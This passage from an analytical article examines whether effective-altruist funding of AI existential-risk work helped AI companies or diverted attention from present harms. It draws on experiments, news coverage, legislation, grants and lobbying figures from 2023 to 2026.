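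Critics on the left have since suggested another way safety money might help the companies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that research meant to make AI safe has often made it more capable instead. One of its examples is reinforcement learning with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. If so, some grants help companies improve their products, regardless of what happens to AI policy in Washington. Jacobin also notes that effective altruists themselves make this criticism, which is hard to explain if the research was a disguised subsidy.

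### Why sincerity does not settle it

Several critics of the movement reject the strong form of this argument. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Connell, who had called effective altruism a "cult", said its members "firmly believe that they're doing good" and found this "heartbreaking". Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement and became one of its harshest critics, said they "literally believe that they're saving the world". Lieu also thought the people who warned him were sincere.

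Hanson explained how sincere people could still end up favouring the leading companies. He said many effective altruists think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" are safer, so they are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. People who reason this way accept the companies' gain as a side effect of safety. The weak form of the argument can therefore be true even if nobody has a hidden purpose, and critics who care about concentrated power have just as much reason to object.

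The strong form of the argument needs evidence about intentions, such as a memo, a grant made on commercial grounds, or a funder who dropped a proposal because it would hurt Anthropic. Bordelon reported no such evidence. He reported conflicts of interest, which are reasons for disclosure and scrutiny but do not prove that anyone acted on them. Sincerity is not a complete defence, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied in 2026 that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

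### The same accusation from the other side

The claim spread quickly among people who wanted fewer rules. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and leading accelerationist, reacted to Politico's reporting by calling AI safety a "cynical astroturf campaign". Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told reporters in November 2023 that open-source developers were "furious" and "think there's a cabal to kill open-source AI". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, borrowed the ethics researchers' argument, warning against letting speculation about the future crowd out nearer problems.

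All three worked for firms with something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and IBM and Meta launched a consortium to promote open-source AI that December. Anyone who distrusts Open Philanthropy because of Moskovitz's shares has the same reason to distrust Andreessen. These financial interests do not make any of the three wrong about licensing, where their argument was much the same as Raji's.

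The agreement does not go far beyond licensing, as a comparison of the camps' usual positions shows.

| | AI ethics researchers | Accelerationists | Existential-risk funders and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Speculation crowds out present harms and strengthens big companies | Exaggerated fear slows progress and shuts out competitors | Companies may build systems that nobody can control |
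| Remedy | Binding rules for AI already in use | Few new rules | Tests, reporting and limits for the most advanced models |
| Licensing | Raji and Venkatasubramanian object | Oppose | Several grantees favour it |
| Limits on open models | Often wary | Oppose | Some favour them |
| A rule against biased facial recognition | Favour | Tend to resist | Few campaign for one |

Ethics researchers and accelerationists both oppose licensing, which would let the government decide who may build advanced AI. Both expect the largest companies to get permission first. Raji objects to monopoly and would be content with strict rules that apply to every company, while accelerationists object to having to ask permission at all.

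The two camps disagree about a rule on facial recognition because it would restrain start-ups and large companies alike, without affecting who may enter the market. People who want to stop wrongful arrests would welcome it, but people who want less regulation would not. The funders are closer to indifferent than opposed to such a rule. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), Tuna said that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that her organisation's "comparative advantage" lay in the safety of increasingly capable systems.

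### One family of ideas

Some ethics researchers think the accelerationists are closer to the people they attack than to anyone else. Gebru and Torres argued this in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism (the belief that technology should radically enhance human beings), effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence, a system that could outdo people at almost everything, to these ideologies, and the ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those for safety.

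Torres told Bordelon that people in this tradition agree a superintelligence could bring immense rewards, such as colonies on other planets or even eternal life, but disagree about how hard it would be to control. Optimists expect control to be fairly easy, while "doomers" expect annihilation by default. On this view, Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about the odds of success for a project that Gebru and Torres would abandon.

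The theory explains why ethics researchers did not treat accelerationists as allies, even when both groups made the same complaint. It is less useful for judging policy, because two people can share a picture of the future and want opposite laws, as the positions on licensing and open models show. By 2026, many people also feared advanced AI without holding any of the seven ideologies.

### Political alignments from 2024 to 2026

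The accelerationists and their industry allies were the first to turn the backlash into political influence. In May 2024, Politico reported that a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta was gaining ground in Congress. Its supporters included Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists described AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict safety rules would help China. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path". Lieu, once "freaked out" by frontier models, now wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

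Ethics researchers had asked much the same question. But this campaign's answer was lighter regulation, and it had no interest in rules on hiring software or facial recognition as an alternative to licensing.

Ted Cruz borrowed more heavily in a September 2024 letter to Matheny about RAND's part in Biden's executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He repeatedly cited Politico's stories, along with Brian Chen's *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, a Tech Policy Press essay. He argued that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies", which is the weak form of the motive claim. He also noted that Matheny sat on the Horizon Institute's board and that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress.

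Parts of the letter go beyond the evidence. Cruz cited Politico when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but Politico had reported that the foundation had ties to the companies, not that it was part of them. The rest of the letter would have dismayed most ethics researchers. Cruz attacked "woke" safety standards and treated work on disinformation as censorship. He also objected to the broad definition of AI risk that ethics researchers had been asking for and Harris had used, which covered threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole.

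In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. He also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

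The poll shows a difference between two countries, which could have many causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not what the donors talk about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, which was not the result the foundation wanted. Sacks's theory is also awkward for the ethics researchers, because it treats worry about present harms as a product of the same propaganda.

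By 2026 the two companies at the centre of the 2023 charge, OpenAI and Anthropic, were on opposite sides of the dispute over AI rules. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm were among the donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules and raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. By June Public First's advocacy group had raised more than $80 million, with separate funds for Republicans and Democrats, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

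Opponents of regulation therefore changed their accusation, now saying that safety rules would favour Anthropic alone, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported. Anthropic answered that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Its donation makes its interest in the outcome much plainer than it was in 2023. But OpenAI's co-founder was funding the other side, so it is no longer plausible that the leading companies share one interest in alarm. The two sides' tactics have also become harder to tell apart. A group run by Leading the Future offered influencers $5,000 a video to warn about China's AI, while safety groups sponsored videos about human extinction.

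Some of the old opponents of existential-risk talk also gained new supporters. Public First's advocacy group backed Foushee, who in 2023 had dismissed existential risks as science fiction. She may not have changed her mind, since someone can want rules for AI companies without fearing extinction.

A 2026 declaration of AI policy priorities also drew support from groups with different concerns. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it, and Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both endorsed it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute called AI "the only issue" on which such people were "fighting for the same thing". The signatories called for human control of AI and accountability from AI companies, which a union worried about jobs and a group worried about extinction can both support.

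Bordelon reported no comparable partnership between the ethics researchers and the accelerationists, such as a joint campaign, shared funding or a common bill. The two groups shared a target and an argument about licensing, but industry lobbyists and Republican senators made more political use of both than the researchers did. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, thought the money on both sides had made matters worse. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

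## Evidence on whether present harms lost attention or money

According to both the attention and funding claims, existential risk took attention or money that present harms would otherwise have received. This is hard to measure. Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, all on present harms, and 20 the next year, with 16 on present harms and 4 on existential risk. The share of hearings on present harms has fallen from 100 per cent to 80 per cent, but the number has risen from 10 to 16.

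A critic could cite the first pair of figures and a funder the second, but neither pair shows how the existential-risk money affected the number of hearings on present harms. That depends on how many there would have been without the money, which nobody can observe. If the excitement over ChatGPT would have produced 20 hearings anyway, all on present harms, the money reduced that number by 4. If the committee would otherwise have held only 12, the money increased it by 4.

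### Public concern

Experiments come closest to supplying the missing comparison, because researchers can show alarming material to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

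One group of participants read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. Each participant in these groups read five headlines with their opening lines, while the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

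Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and what their impact would be if they happened. The February study measured capability, the May study measured likelihood and impact, and the June study measured all three. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on each scale. Hoes and Gilardi also corrected their results for the number of tests, because when many hypotheses are tested, some will look significant by chance.

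| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
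| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in May fits the distraction charge. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear again in the larger June study. The other effects on present harms were all positive, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

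The paper's title is a little too confident, given the May result. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

These experiments are evidence against one version of the attention claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They have little bearing on Venkatasubramanian's argument about scarcity, since a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while legislatures have limited time and foundations limited money. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing about AI from staff, lobbyists and colleagues for months, as lawmakers do.

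Public interest in extinction from AI seems to have been modest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and to children mobilised them most. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Most of the researchers work at organisations concerned with AI risk, and they recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms instead.

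### News coverage and searches

News editors also have limited space, so their choices are a better test than survey ratings of whether harms compete for attention. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI in articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3 per cent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 per cent covered malicious use, and 20.2 per cent covered discrimination and toxic content.

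The category that includes extinction appeared in 20.0 per cent of the American articles, but it also covers ordinary failures, such as chatbots with weak safeguards. Extinction therefore did not dominate the coverage. However, the sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and the analysis treats nearly three years as one period. Present harms could have lost attention in the spring of 2023 without these percentages showing it.

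In December 2023 an AI governance researcher who described himself as closer to the existential-risk camp looked for changes over time, using five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism.

He used search data from January 2022 onwards and tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. He estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk lowered searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by the same amount. An increase of that size would move a topic from an average week to one busier than 62 per cent of weeks. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

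He called this weak evidence, because other causes could have moved several kinds of search at once. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. Searches for it rose by 1.3 standard deviations after existential risk became prominent. If his estimate is right, they would have risen further without the alarm over existential risk, much as the invented committee might have held 20 hearings on present harms instead of 16.

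The advocates' followings grew at least as fast during and after the alarm of spring 2023 as before it. They found an audience, perhaps partly because they were answering the alarm, but this growth is weak evidence of whether anyone inspected hiring software. He admitted that the comparison with environmentalism settled nothing. He concluded that the five kinds of evidence together gave some reason to doubt the distraction charge up to that point, less than a year after the alarm began.

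### The British summit and Biden's order

Two government initiatives from the autumn of 2023 give conflicting evidence on whether present harms lost attention. Britain's AI Safety Summit, in November, is the clearest case of existential risk taking up most of an agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness.

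The organisers said they did not mean to minimise present harms, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable focus for an international meeting, because a runaway AI would cross borders, while a biased benefits system usually affects only one country. But it answers the critics only if those processes and governments then dealt with the present harms.

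President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, is better evidence for the funders. RAND's staff had helped shape it, so if their influence was pushing present harms out of policy, one would expect to see that in the order. But the order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive".

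The order's strongest requirement for AI companies was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, whereas many of its provisions on bias directed agencies to write guidance. The Commerce Department began requiring the reports in early 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. A critic could fairly say that the order addressed catastrophic risk more forcefully than civil rights.

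President Trump revoked all of President Biden's AI executive order in January 2025, and in December 2025 he issued an order of his own that tries to stop states from regulating AI. His administration wanted fewer rules on both present harms and catastrophic risk, so both lost their place in federal policy.

### What legislatures passed

By early 2026 Congress had failed to regulate AI "in any meaningful way", as Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) put it in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The main exception, the Take It Down Act of 2025, was narrow and dealt with a present harm. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them.

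POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. The American Action Forum, a nonprofit, classed about half of them as "mitigating harms". That label could cover bills on present harms or existential risk, so the count cannot show which had more support.

The states did far more, and most of it concerned present harms. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that legislators introduced over 1,000 AI measures in 2025, and lists deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination, biometric surveillance and consumer deception among the subjects of state rules. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, but later postponed its start date. Illinois passed a law that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

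Laws on catastrophic risk were fewer and came later. California and New York each enacted one in 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state set up the kind of licensing system Raji and Venkatasubramanian had feared.

A count of laws is a crude measure, because one hard-fought bill on frontier models can take more of a legislature's time than ten on deepfakes, and a deepfake law doesn't help someone wrongly rejected for a job by a computer. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that present harms lost attention. In the states, bills on present harms passed in the same years as the warnings about extinction, sometimes in the same legislature.

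The claim is more plausible for Congress, which passed so little, but Congress was neglecting automated bias and privacy before Horizon's fellows could have distracted it. A bill to make companies assess their automated decisions for bias failed in 2019 and again in 2022. A committee approved a broad privacy bill in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The most the critics can argue is that ChatGPT created an unusual opening in 2023 and that Congress missed it because of the alarm about extinction.

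### Philanthropic money

Open Philanthropy granted CSET and RAND about $132 million between 2019 and 2023. Part of that money paid for biosecurity and general security research, so the total overstates what the two institutions received for work on existential risk from AI. The total also excludes Open Philanthropy's other grantees.

Funding for work on present harms grew in the same period. On 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for this work, without saying over how many years. In October 2025, a group of ten that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations launched Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. Its subjects include democracy, education, culture and work, so some of the money will go to projects that have little to do with preventing harm.

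Comparing grants to the same organisation over time is fairer than comparing the $132 million with the $500 million. The first sum was granted to two institutions, while the second is a promise from ten donors to fund many kinds of work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

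Two of the best-known critics' organisations kept their funding when existential risk became prominent. However, Ford may have decided on the 2023 grants before the alarm about existential risk began, and lesser-known groups might have lost donors even if well-known ones did not.

Open Philanthropy also probably would not have spent the money on AI's present harms if it had ignored existential risk. Its other large programmes were in fields such as global health and farm animal welfare, which were more likely to receive the money than research on facial recognition. If existential-risk grants did draw anything away from work on present harms, it was probably people rather than money. A young researcher who might have studied hiring software can take a post in biosecurity instead, and that loss would not appear in any foundation's budget.

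### Lobbying money

Industry lobbying is a competing explanation for the neglect of present harms. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Many worked for several clients. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of lobbyist-client pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

Companies and other clients paid outside lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and nearly $300 million from 2023 through 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These totals exclude companies' own lobbying staff but include some work on other subjects, because firms do not have to report how much of a fee was for AI.

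Later figures cannot be added to that series. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports spending of more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government had earlier called the $37.2 million it counted for the last quarter of 2025 a record, so the two counts must use different methods.

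Other figures cover everything a company lobbies about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to POGO. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months. Meta also has social media interests, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the money concerned AI.

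Not all of this money was spent opposing rules on present harms. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to defend copyright against AI companies. Some AI companies favour more oversight. Lobbying reports do not include spending by the super PACs on each side of the dispute over oversight.

Tanglis and O'Grady believe the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. They may be right, but their figures have the same weakness as the case against Open Philanthropy, since a count of lobbyists cannot show what Congress would have done without them. The industry still has an obvious motive to oppose a law on biased hiring software, because it would cost its members money, whereas existential-risk funders would lose nothing.

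A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, whereas a Horizon fellow already works in the office. A small grant for fellowships could therefore buy more influence than a comparison of dollar totals would suggest.

### Self-censorship and intent

Counts of grants, laws or lobbyists can neither confirm nor refute the kind of pressure Connell describes. If a biosecurity researcher dropped a study of ordinary laboratory accidents because a donor preferred to fund work on catastrophes, her centre's income and the number of hearings would stay the same, and there would be no record of the unwritten study. An independent survey could help by asking Open Philanthropy's grantees and rejected applicants what they had stopped studying or saying, but the people with the most to fear from a donor would be the least likely to answer, even anonymously.

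Donors' intent is just as hard to infer from these figures, since a donor who feared extinction could have made the same grants as one who wanted to protect shares in Anthropic. Companies' conduct offers a few hints. Swoboda and colleagues, for instance, argue that OpenAI's restrictive agreements suggest it wanted less discussion of every kind of harm, which would be surprising if it were using extinction as a distraction. This is still an inference from behaviour, and it concerns a company rather than the donors who paid for the fellows.
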